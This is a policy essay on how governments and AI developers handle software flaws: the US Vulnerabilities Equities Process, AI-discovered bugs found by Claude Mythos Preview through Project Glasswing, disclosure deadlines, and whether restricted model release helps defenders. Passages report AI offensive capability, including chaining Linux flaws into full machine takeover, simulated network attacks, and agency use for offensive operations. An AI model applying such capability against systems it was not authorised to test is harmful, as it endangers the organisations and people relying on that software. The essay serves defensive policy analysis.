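Officials have options besides telling the maker about a flaw or keeping it secret. They can advise some organisations on protecting themselves without revealing the flaw, or limit how agencies use it. They can warn American and allied government bodies at a classified level. They can also inform the maker by "indirect means", which Zero Day notes the charter does not explain. These measures have limits. A classified warning protects a ministry but not a hospital, and advice to block one kind of traffic may show a careful reader where the flaw is.

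### Weighing an invented flaw

Annex B of the charter lists the questions officials should consider. Most of them are about defence. Officials ask how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether owners would install a patch. They also ask how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, police or military work, and whether the agency could get the same results another way. Two shorter parts cover how relations with industry and with other countries might change if people learned that the government had known about the flaw.

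Some of the defensive questions can count against disclosure. Officials must consider whether adversaries would work out the flaw from the patch and attack unpatched machines. They must also judge whether enough owners would install the patch to make up for the harm of revealing the flaw to attackers.

In a hypothetical case, the NSA finds a flaw in a remote-access gateway, a device that lets staff connect to their employer's network from home. Anyone who can reach the gateway over the internet can use the flaw to take control of it without a password. American organisations, including hospitals and water companies, use 6,000 of these gateways. A firm that makes missile parts for a hostile government also uses one. The NSA uses the flaw to read the firm's files and recommends keeping the flaw secret, but the Department of Homeland Security objects.

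Some of the answers are easy. The flaw is severe, an attacker needs no special access, and changing the gateway's settings would not help. The NSA has no other way into the missile firm. Officials have to estimate the others. Suppose they think attackers have a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw in the next year, and would get into all 6,000 American gateways before anybody noticed if they did. Keeping the flaw secret for a year then leads to 600 expected break-ins. Suppose they also think that if the maker released a patch, attackers would study it and get into 5 percent of the gateways, or 300, before the owners installed it. Disclosure would then mean 300 fewer expected break-ins than secrecy, and the board would have to decide whether the missile intelligence is worth more than preventing those break-ins.

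If attackers have only a 2 percent chance of finding the flaw, keeping it secret leads to 120 expected break-ins in the first year, compared with 300 after disclosure. In that case, the NSA could argue that secrecy protects Americans even without counting the value of the intelligence.

That argument would be misleading, because secrecy mostly postpones the 300 break-ins. Attackers can study the patch whenever the maker releases it. Unless the gateways go out of use first or a programmer removes the flaw by accident, the break-ins will happen anyway, and each year of secrecy adds a new risk on top of them. A board that looks ahead one year at a time could easily miss this.

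Real officials have little basis for any of these numbers. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and was previously a security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists for judging the risk. Microsoft may know how many of its direct customers use a piece of code, but it can't easily tell how many other companies have built that code into medical devices or banking machines. She asked how the government could judge the risk better than the software's makers.

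Even with perfect estimates, the NSA and Homeland Security could disagree about how to vote on the gateway flaw, because Annex B does not assign weights to its questions and officials have no standard way to compare 300 break-ins with intelligence on a missile programme. They might compromise, perhaps by letting the NSA use the flaw only against the missile firm while Homeland Security urged water companies to restrict access to their gateways. The board would then review the flaw again after a year.

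### The published record

The only public figures cover the fiscal year that ended in September 2023 and come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 flaws that year, to makers or to the public. Of these, 29 were going through the process for the first time, and the board had kept the other 10 secret in one or more earlier years.

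The government has not published how many flaws the board reviewed in 2023, how many it kept, or how many it holds altogether. The law has required ODNI to publish a page like this every year since 2018, but the 2023 page was the only one available when Zero Day reported on it. ODNI does not seem to have published one for any later year.

In 2023 the board disclosed 29 flaws that it was reviewing for the first time. If those were 90 percent of the new flaws it reviewed, the share Bossert gave after WannaCry, it kept about three. Yet in the same year it disclosed ten flaws that it had kept earlier, more than three years' worth at that rate. The board may have kept a larger share in earlier years or reviewed more flaws, or 2023 may have been an unusual year. One year's figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, and the 90 percent figure excludes any flaws that agencies never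 submitted.

Moussouris also concluded that each time the board had reviewed the ten older flaws before, it must have decided that the risk had not grown enough to stop using them. Nobody outside the government knows what changed. If the board disclosed them because other people had started using them, that would be evidence of how often others find flaws the government is keeping secret. But the flaws may just have stopped being useful.

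ODNI could not say how many of the 39 flaws vendors had patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. This is odd, since the charter expects the agency that discloses a flaw to follow up so that the board can judge whether the vendor has done enough. Perhaps somebody outside the intelligence agencies keeps track. If nobody does, the board is deciding to disclose flaws partly because it expects patches, without finding out whether vendors release them.

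### What the board does not see

Agencies do not have to submit every flaw they hold. The charter allows exceptions for agreements with partners and for sensitive operations, with details in the classified Annex C. An agency with an exempt flaw keeps its own record of it and reports it directly to the board's chair. The other members learn only how many exempt flaws each agency has.

According to Zero Day, the exceptions to the review include flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement and those that a foreign government shares under a formal understanding. The government has reason to exempt them, because sellers and allies might stop offering flaws if it passed them on to the makers. But a seller usually wants a non-disclosure agreement because it hopes to sell the same flaw to other customers, who can then use it too. Some of the exempt flaws are therefore probably among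 the most dangerous to keep secret. An agency can also avoid the board's scrutiny by agreeing to non-disclosure when it buys a flaw.

Another common worry is that the NSA must act as a neutral secretariat while being one of the main users of the flaws under discussion. It passes messages between the participants, keeps the records and writes the annual report. The NSA also has some interest in disclosure, however. Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that the agency's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers. The larger problem is that nobody independent of the participating agencies checks the records.

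Every member of the board works for the government, and when the first charter came out, civil liberties groups complained that nobody on the board represented the public. The Department of Health is not a permanent member. Other departments may join a discussion only if they hear about the flaw and can show a stake in it. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 figures, said that the public does not know how often agencies with an interest in attack outvote those responsible for defence.

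Most of the process is also policy rather than law. Congress has written the reporting requirement into law, but a president can change the rest as long as the administration notifies the intelligence committees. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University and former strategist at the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, could "easily imagine" an administration reversing the default, so that agencies keep flaws unless they have a reason to disclose them. Amy Gaudion notes in *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* that scholars, journalists and former officials have warned since the process began about its loopholes and the need for oversight. These criticisms are mostly about whether officials actually weigh each flaw as the charter describes, so someone who thinks the government should keep some flaws could accept nearly all of them.

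### Other governments

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own process in 2018, and its default is also to disclose flaws. GCHQ makes the decision largely internally, with a leading role for its defensive branch, the National Cyber Security Centre. The American process, by contrast, includes departments that do no intelligence work.

Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rules also restrict what researchers may publish before a patch is ready. The Chinese government can therefore learn about flaws that companies and researchers have found while those flaws are still usable. The VEP deals with the opposite situation, in which the government knows about a flaw and the maker does not. China has no publicly known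 process for deciding when to tell a maker about flaws that state hackers have found, which fits Ledgett's expectation.

### When private AI finds the same flaws

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for sharing documents at work, according to a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished. That is nearly six times the number of vulnerabilities the US government disclosed through the VEP in all of fiscal 2023.

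The US government may already have known about some flaws that Mythos finds. Dean Ball argues in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that a company that maintains software almost always wants to fix its flaws, while a government sometimes wants to leave them open. When a company like Microsoft runs Mythos on its own code, it may find and patch a flaw without knowing that an American agency has kept it secret. The agency can then no longer exploit the flaw, even though no board has voted to disclose it. Ball accepts that this would slightly weaken America's ability to attack, but says he would happily make that trade. He adds that Mythos may also be uncovering flaws that China, Russia or Iran had found and were already using.

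Ball therefore warns against regulation that lets the government control who may use such models, because the government is the only legitimate actor with an incentive to leave software insecure. He wants its role to be limited and clear so that companies can keep using the models for defence, but he does not want the United States to give up offensive hacking.

Outsiders cannot check how many of the agencies' secret flaws companies have removed in this way, because an agency that complained would reveal what it had been holding. The effect on the board's calculations is still fairly clear. An agency can expect less intelligence from keeping a flaw that a defender is likely to find within months, and keeping it is more dangerous for everybody else if an attacker is likely to find it, so some flaws that were worth keeping in 2023 may no longer be.

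Agencies can use the same models to replace the flaws they lose. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relays a report that the NSA is doing so, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. Officials who follow Annex B must ask whether an agency has another way to get the same intelligence, and an agency with a good supply of new flaws will more often have one. That weakens the case for keeping any one flaw. But the agency could hold a larger stock overall, made up of flaws it expects to lose sooner.

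Healey and Daniel argue that this flood of AI-found flaws requires changes to how the United States keeps flaws for offensive operations. Daniel's view carries some weight because he worked on the process at the White House. They seem right about the need for change, if only because of the volume. If agencies found 5,000 qualifying flaws a year with AI, a board that meets monthly would have more than 400 to review at each meeting. Agencies would have to agree on nearly all of them beforehand, or the government would have to set rules that sort flaws automatically and leave only the hardest cases to the board. Such rules would work best with disclosure as the default, since officials could then spend their time on the few flaws that somebody wanted to keep.

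Software makers are struggling with the numbers too. By about the start of September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 2,300 flaws in open-source software through Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected defenders access to Mythos, and knew of patches for 421, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). By November, the number of flaws it had reported had more than doubled, while the number of patches it knew of had risen by only about half. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed publicly in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Soon afterwards, outages hit organisations including Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA, which suggested that hurried patching was causing failures.

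An agency could argue for secrecy on the grounds that a maker with thousands of flaws to fix may take a long time to patch one more. This argument is weak for the flaws an agency most wants to keep, because the maker would probably prioritize a flaw like the one EternalBlue exploited if the agency disclosed it.

The government has set up a separate system for flaws that AI finds. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley, describes Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse for companies. It checks their reports, removes duplicates and sends confirmed flaws to vendors through CISA's existing disclosure platform. CISA runs it with the Treasury and the Department of War, the new name for the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. Gold Eagle could speed up patching, but it could also give the NSA's parent department access to many flaws before they are fixed.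 The guide covers liability and confidentiality for companies but does not discuss whether an agency may use a flaw that a company has reported. The 2017 VEP charter exempts flaws that researchers find and intend to disclose quickly from the board's review, so flaws reported to Gold Eagle may bypass the board.

Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, describes a growing tension between offensive and defensive interests in an article whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026). She wants governments to concentrate on repairs, through coordinated patching and sustained investment in automated repair, before adversaries can use the flaws AI finds. A reader who commented on the post expects the surge in discoveries to be temporary. He thinks the models are finding mistakes neglected for decades, and that the number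 of new findings will fall much lower fairly quickly. If he is right, the board will eventually have fewer flaws to review, but each decision will matter more, because neither agencies nor attackers will easily replace a flaw they lose.

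## The case for restricted release: a head start for defenders

A developer whose model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws can release it, keep it secret, or announce what it can do and let only chosen defenders use it. Supporters of the last option, restricted release, assume that attackers will soon have similar models, and they want defenders to use the time until then to fix the flaws those models would find. Security researchers already handle individual flaws in much the same way, telling the software's maker first and everyone else later.

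### Secrecy with a deadline

Coordinated disclosure combines a private report of a flaw to the software's maker with a fixed date for publishing the details. The report lets the maker write a patch before most attackers know about the flaw, and the date discourages delay.

Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for zero-days, adopted deadlines because makers were taking too long to release patches. By mid-2019, according to Google Project Zero (2019), makers had fixed 95.5 percent of the flaws it reported in time. The team published details of another 95 flaws that had no patch. Publishing them exposed the software's users, but makers would presumably have ignored a deadline that nobody enforced.

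Under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, introduced in 2021, a maker had 90 days to release a patch, or only seven if attackers were already using the flaw. If the maker met the 90-day deadline, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing so that owners could install the patch. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team would also tell the public the maker, the product and the deadline about a week after reporting a flaw, while keeping the technical details secret. This is close to what advocates of restricted release want for AI, since the public learns that a danger exists without getting the means to exploit it.

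AI has since made this schedule look slow. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with no extra time for customers to install the fix. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Makers and their customers previously had up to 120 days, so they will lose three quarters of that time in about fourteen months.

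Silvanovich argues that attackers using language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details after the patch is out mainly hides them from people who aren't attackers and may give owners a false sense of safety. Several parties are also more likely to find the same flaw. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it has no time to negotiate with makers over each one.

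The makers that Project Zero consulted did not want the change to take effect immediately. They warned that Project Zero would publish flaws they could not fix in time, and that their engineers would fix flaws with a short deadline before more serious ones that had no such deadline. Some makers might decide they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero therefore phased the change in, but it refused to give makers more time for less severe flaws. Silvanovich points out that severity affects how much harm an attacker can do with a flaw, not whether an attacker will find it.

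### Adaptation buffers and differential access

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes a similar argument about whole capabilities. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to prevent any spread of models that terrorists could misuse. Toner thinks this would fail because matching a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, even as training the world's best model gets more expensive. Within a couple of years, a gaming chip can often do what once took a world-class computing cluster. A government can keep track of the few companies able to build the best model, but to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, away from everyone, it would have to watch more and more people and would still eventually fail.

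Toner calls the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widespread an "adaptation buffer". She wants governments and companies to use it to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the best models into defensive software and plan for recovery after a large attack. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying openly available versions of a model, or by forecasting a dangerous ability sooner so that this work starts earlier. The need to prepare is also a reason to announce a capability while withholding the model, because hospitals and power companies can't prepare for a capability they don't know about.

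She does not promise that it will work. The buffer might be too short, critical infrastructure might be too hard to overhaul, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking. She also does not apply the argument to AI systems that escape human control, because societies have no experience of adapting to that.

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, who have both worked on AI security at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, coined the term "differential access" in a May 2025 report. It means shaping who can use advanced AI for cybersecurity to give defenders the largest possible advantage over attackers. The report proposed small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic took roughly this approach eleven months later, and all three organisations were among its partners.

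Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, accept that restriction delays the benefits of a new model, makes the developer's statements harder to verify and divides organisations into those with access and those without. They also think restriction achieves little by itself. They compare it to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for about two years. China's vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few elderly people took them, so a wave of deaths followed when the policy ended.

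A software maker facing a Project Zero disclosure deadline knows when the details of a flaw will become public, but defenders in an adaptation buffer don't know when their early access to a model will stop giving them an advantage. That depends on when a rival developer catches up or someone steals the weights. The defenders are also under less pressure to hurry, because nobody publishes the flaws they have failed to fix.

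### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been present for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that someone with an ordinary user account could take complete control of the machine.

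Anthropic had not trained the model for hacking. Mosk attributes the ability to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, and collects independent tests that support the company's account. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, though nobody was defending the network. On ExploitBench, a test of writing working exploits, it scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for the best model Anthropic then sold to the public.

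The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. It gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but hoped to offer models of similar ability once it could reliably block their most dangerous uses.

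OpenAI took a less restrictive approach. Ee and Kraprayoon describe its programme as broader distribution with graduated safeguards, in which defenders who qualify get different levels of access to the model GPT-5.4-Cyber.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The expansion brought the total to about 200 groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), and Anthropic declined to name the new ones. On 6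 October, Anthropic moved the members into a larger programme with three levels of access. Security teams can apply to join, and the programme includes newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month or so. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them as serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Anthropic's previous best model. Mozilla's situation is about as favourable to restricted release as any could be, because it employs the people who repair Firefox and the browser normally updates itself.

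### What the public record of flaws shows

Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, tested whether early access made a difference that outsiders can see. He matched 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026 to the firms whose products they affected. For each of 13 firms with early access (the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May), he compared the number of flaws disclosed per month in the six months before the launch and the six months after it.

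Disclosures could have risen in 2026 for other reasons, so he needed to compare against firms that could not have used the model. His main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and several makers of home routers. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025. These firms make similar products and could use Chinese AI models, so the comparison shows what Mythos Preview adds beyond what weaker AI tools provide.

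Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access increased their disclosures by about 120 percent, or about 36 more flaws a month per firm, from a starting level of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their earlier level, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker could use remotely without a password doubled. The firms do not seem to have been clearing out old reports, because the median time between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. When Mosk moved the launch date back a year as a check, the effect disappeared.

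His second comparison group is 26 large firms from outside China, including security companies, chipmakers and banks. Some of them may have joined Glasswing in June, so he stops that comparison in May and finds an increase of only about 40 percent. The early cut-off probably explains much of the difference, since the gap between the Glasswing firms and the Chinese firms was also fairly small in the first two months and grew later.

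It is harder to explain who found the extra flaws. Published finds by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, but this accounts for only about a third of the increase, or two fifths on a more generous count. Reports from outside the affected firm roughly tripled, and independent researchers did not have Mythos. The records often don't name the finder, so the firms' share may be larger. But some of the increase could have come from outsiders using public AI models to search for flaws in the best-known American products. Comparing those products with Chinese ones would remove that effect only if researchers had turned to both equally.

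Mosk also found that, before the launch, attackers were known to have exploited 1.4 percent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. The share of zero-days, flaws that attackers were already exploiting on the day of publication, fell by about 70 percent relative to the Chinese firms and about 60 percent relative to the large firms elsewhere.

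The number of exploited flaws did not change, so these figures don't show that attackers lost ground. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Suppose a firm publishes 100 flaws and attackers use two. If it then publishes 200 and attackers still use two, the exploited share has halved, but its customers have suffered just as many attacks. The zero-day share is especially prone to this effect because makers often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, while scanning code can find flaws that nobody has attacked. Adding many scanned flaws to the total therefore lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

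The result is still mildly good news for restricted release. Publishing twice as many flaws might have given attackers twice as many to exploit, but Mosk found no sign that they used the additional ones. He could rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall, and he calls the decline in the share "suggestive rather than established". If the partners are removing flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, the benefit should appear later, because before the launch attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September.

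The study has other limits. Anthropic chose some of the world's largest technology companies, so a small software maker with the same model might achieve much less. The Chinese firms are mostly far smaller and disclose under different rules. Attacks on their products also take longer to come to light, a median of 175 days after publication, so a one-month comparison misses most of them. Mosk could see when makers released patches but not whether anyone installed them.

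### Many reports and few patches

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, with much less encouraging results. By 22 May, according to Anthropic, the model had flagged 6,202 flaws that it estimated to be serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws had not yet been reported.

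Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Many are volunteers who were already losing time to poor bug reports written by AI. For each real flaw, someone has to understand the report, design a fix, and check that it doesn't break anything else. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so a maintainer handling them one at a time would patch about six in 90 days.

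Anthropic gave three explanations for the small number of patches. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers had probably released patches without announcing them, and the people doing the repairs were overloaded. Later figures allow a test of the first explanation. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches, according to totals from its public dashboard preserved by Openwall (2026), whose mailing list is widely read by open-source security specialists. All of those reports were at least 90 days old by 20 August. On 2 November, the dashboard showed 629 patches. Even if all of them repaired flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers had patched fewer than 40 percent of those flaws after more than five months.

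So the recency of the reports doesn't fully explain why so few were patched. Unannounced patches may account for part of the shortfall, and some reports must have been wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports it had made by November without an outside check. But Anthropic also records that maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports, about seven in ten, and had patched only one in eight, so the work mostly stalls after a report has reached someone.

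Mosk, by contrast, found no slowdown in repairs. He studied flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, had reported to makers, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 percent at the Glasswing firms. His result differs partly because firms such as Microsoft and Cisco pay staff to repair their own products, while a volunteer may look after a widely used program in the evenings. Paid staff at Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in code their employers owned.

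The two sources also count flaws at different stages. A flaw usually enters the public register when its patch is ready, so Mosk's data consist largely of flaws that have already been fixed. Anthropic's dashboard counts a flaw as soon as the model finds it, so its count includes unfixed ones. Large firms may therefore have a backlog too. The 13 firms in the study published about 470 more flaws a month than expected, whereas the roughly 50 early partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones in their first month. Mosk acknowledges that the firms may not have enough people to fix flaws they have not yet disclosed.

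A disclosure deadline works on a company that could fix a flaw sooner but would rather spend the money on something else. It doesn't help a volunteer who already has more reports than they have time to handle, which is a problem for the idea of copying coordinated disclosure. Under a strict 90-day rule, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May would have been published with no known patch available. Project Zero plans to give software makers only 30 days, starting in 2028. Open-source maintainers need money and help more than they need pressure. At the launch, Anthropic announced $100 million to pay for use of the model and $4 million for open-source security organisations.

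Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed. By then many partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches, so repair may partly catch up with discovery. But someone still has to test the patches. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world, so a hospital has good reason to try a patch on a few machines first.

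### Organisations that patch late or lack access

Restricted release mainly helps software makers, and their customers benefit only when they install the patches. Many English hospitals had not done so when WannaCry struck. Hospitals that are slow to patch now receive more patches than before, and attackers can use each one to find the flaw it fixes.

Mosk has some evidence on this danger. Compared with the 26 large firms outside China, the Glasswing firms had no fall in the share of their flaws for which somebody published working exploit code, so the number of such flaws rose by about two thirds. Most people who publish this code are probably researchers demonstrating a flaw, and attacks did not rise measurably. Mosk's findings fit the idea that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws. If AI gives them more capacity, organisations months behind on their patches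 will be the easiest to attack.

Ee and Kraprayoon call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations". Many have survived with weak security because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Access to a model would not help them much, since they lack staff who can supervise it and fit it into equipment that has to keep running. Security companies have little reason to build products for such a small and varied group of customers.

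Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want a government programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, which sped up the development and delivery of Covid vaccines in the United States. Officials would decide which organisations need help first, starting with energy, water, transport and communications. Officials would also pay for tools that suit a water company or a hospital, test them on digital copies of the real systems, and send engineers to install them. The American agency ARPA-H is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment.

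The June expansion brought some healthcare and water organisations into Project Glasswing. But Anthropic had admitted about 200 groups, and it thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

Chinese and Russian firms cannot join at any level. People in many other countries use routers and cameras made by Chinese companies, and attackers take over these devices in large numbers for further attacks. Excluding the makers therefore leaves people elsewhere at risk, including the customers of Glasswing partners. The obvious reason to exclude Chinese companies is that they have to report flaws in their products to their government, and anyone who can use the model to find flaws for defence can also use it to find them for attack.

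Outside researchers may make up a little of the difference. Mosk followed 7,237 of them and found that, after the launch, those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' products reported 57 percent fewer flaws in those products and about two and a half times as many in the products of other firms outside China. But the typical researcher finds few flaws, so even among these specialists the drop amounts to about one flaw per researcher every two years, and part of it may have begun before the launch.

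Aspen Digital argues more broadly that restriction helps less as cheap open-weight models approach the best closed ones, and that it hinders defenders. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in in July 2026, the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked its requests for help, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Companies that rely on restricted models must also plan for losing access to them. Some may have lost access when the US government limited exports of two newer Anthropic models for part of June. Aspen Digital would rather the government helped infrastructure operators obtain AI tools and trained them to judge the results.

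This is a good argument against restricting a model indefinitely, but a weaker one against a limited delay, which Toner supports as a way to lengthen the buffer. A few months is long enough for Mozilla to fix its browser and send users the new version, but too short for a hospital whose scanner only the supplier can update.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

When a developer announces a capability but withholds the model, the public has to rely on the developer for much of what it knows about the danger and the benefits. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, from June, Schneier (2026) welcomed the number of flaws found but noted that almost none had been patched. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Aspen Digital also notes that the company did not publish its raw data.

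Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for withholding the details. At the launch, it wrote that more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. But Anthropic also benefits from the secrecy, because it sells access to the model and any exaggeration would be hard to expose.

Outsiders can check more now than they could in April. The British tests and Mosk's figures do not depend on Anthropic's word, and both suggest that the capability is real. The hashes Anthropic publishes will allow more checks later. But the figure of more than 10,000 serious flaws was reported by Anthropic from its partners' accounts, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those flaws remain unfixed. Most of the roughly 200 participants are unnamed, so a hospital may not know whether the firm that makes its equipment is among them.

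Anthropic could follow Project Zero's 2025 trial and publish the maker, the product and the date of each report while keeping the technical details secret. Customers would then know which suppliers had yet to fix serious flaws, and could press the slow ones to explain the delay. In 2025 this information helped attackers very little, because they still had to find the flaw themselves. Once they have a model that can search a whole program cheaply, the name of the product may be most of what they need.

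## The case against the comparison: AI capabilities have no patch

Project Zero, Microsoft and the officials who run the Vulnerabilities Equities Process disagree about when to disclose a software flaw, but they all expect disclosure to lead to a patch. Critics of the comparison with AI doubt that announcing a capability leads to a similar fix. If a developer reveals that its model is good at designing pathogens, no software maker can issue an update that removes the danger.

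The AI governance researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe made the best-known version of this objection in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They noticed that AI researchers arguing about whether to publish risky work had borrowed both concepts and conclusions from the older debate about software flaws. Openness has a good reputation in computer security because disclosing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe think this advantage depends on features of software that AI research may lack.

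### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

They ask whether publishing a piece of research helps people who want to misuse it more than it helps people trying to prevent misuse.

Attackers gain less from a publication if they would have discovered the same thing themselves or learned it from each other. A criminal may well find a flaw in a program before its maker does, and then disclosure mostly informs the maker. But few criminals could repeat a leading AI company's experiments, so a paper on those experiments may contain something they would never have found.

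Attackers also have to be able to understand and apply what they read. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), notices of software flaws used to contain too little detail to reconstruct the flaw, so many attacks began only after a researcher published a working demonstration. AI research can leave attackers with much less to do, depending on what the researchers publish. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between an idea, the code that implements it and the trained weights. Someone who downloads the weights needs hardly any understanding of how the developer produced them.

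The other factors concern defence. Publication helps defenders if it leads more people to look for a remedy, if a good remedy exists, and if that remedy can reach everybody who needs it at a reasonable cost. Software does well on all three. One company usually wrote the program, has its source code and wants to fix the flaw. It is normally a mistake that a small change can correct, and the corrected program costs almost nothing to copy.

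Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software security with other fields. If someone publishes a way to work out a building's master key, the owner may have to replace the locks door by door. Research that makes a virus more dangerous might help vaccine developers, but a vaccine takes much longer than a software update, and nobody can patch the human body. Research on nuclear weapons helps defenders even less.

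Some AI research is closer to these fields than to software because the weak point is in society. Suppose a company publishes a system that imitates voices. Patching that weak point would require banks to stop identifying customers by voice and families to be suspicious of calls that seem to come from a relative in trouble. People can learn such habits, but slowly, and no single organisation is responsible for teaching them.

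Disclosure often favours defence in software, but Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that nobody can assume it therefore does in AI. They do not conclude that AI researchers should keep their work secret. They list the factors that matter without weighting them, as Annex B of the US charter does, so two people could accept every factor and still disagree about a particular paper.

Software flaws are also harder to fix than the contrast suggests. English hospitals had a free and complete patch for the flaw behind WannaCry, but many did not install it. Some flaws have no real patch. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) gives the examples of Spectre, a class of flaws in the design of modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure system for directing internet traffic that is too entrenched to replace. In these cases, engineers block known attacks, make others harder and add layers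 of protection. Defenders could respond to many AI capabilities in roughly the same way. Researchers disclosed Spectre even though nobody could fully repair it, so the lack of a patch does not by itself rule out disclosure.

### How a capability differs from a flaw

A zero-day is a flaw in someone else's product. The NSA could not repair Windows, so it had to tell Microsoft about a flaw to get it fixed. An AI capability belongs to the company that trained the model, and only that company can restrict, retrain or withdraw the model. Anyone else who learns of the capability can only prepare for it. A developer arguably has more responsibility than the NSA had, because it created the danger it is announcing, while American officials can fairly say that the flaws they keep secret would exist anyway.

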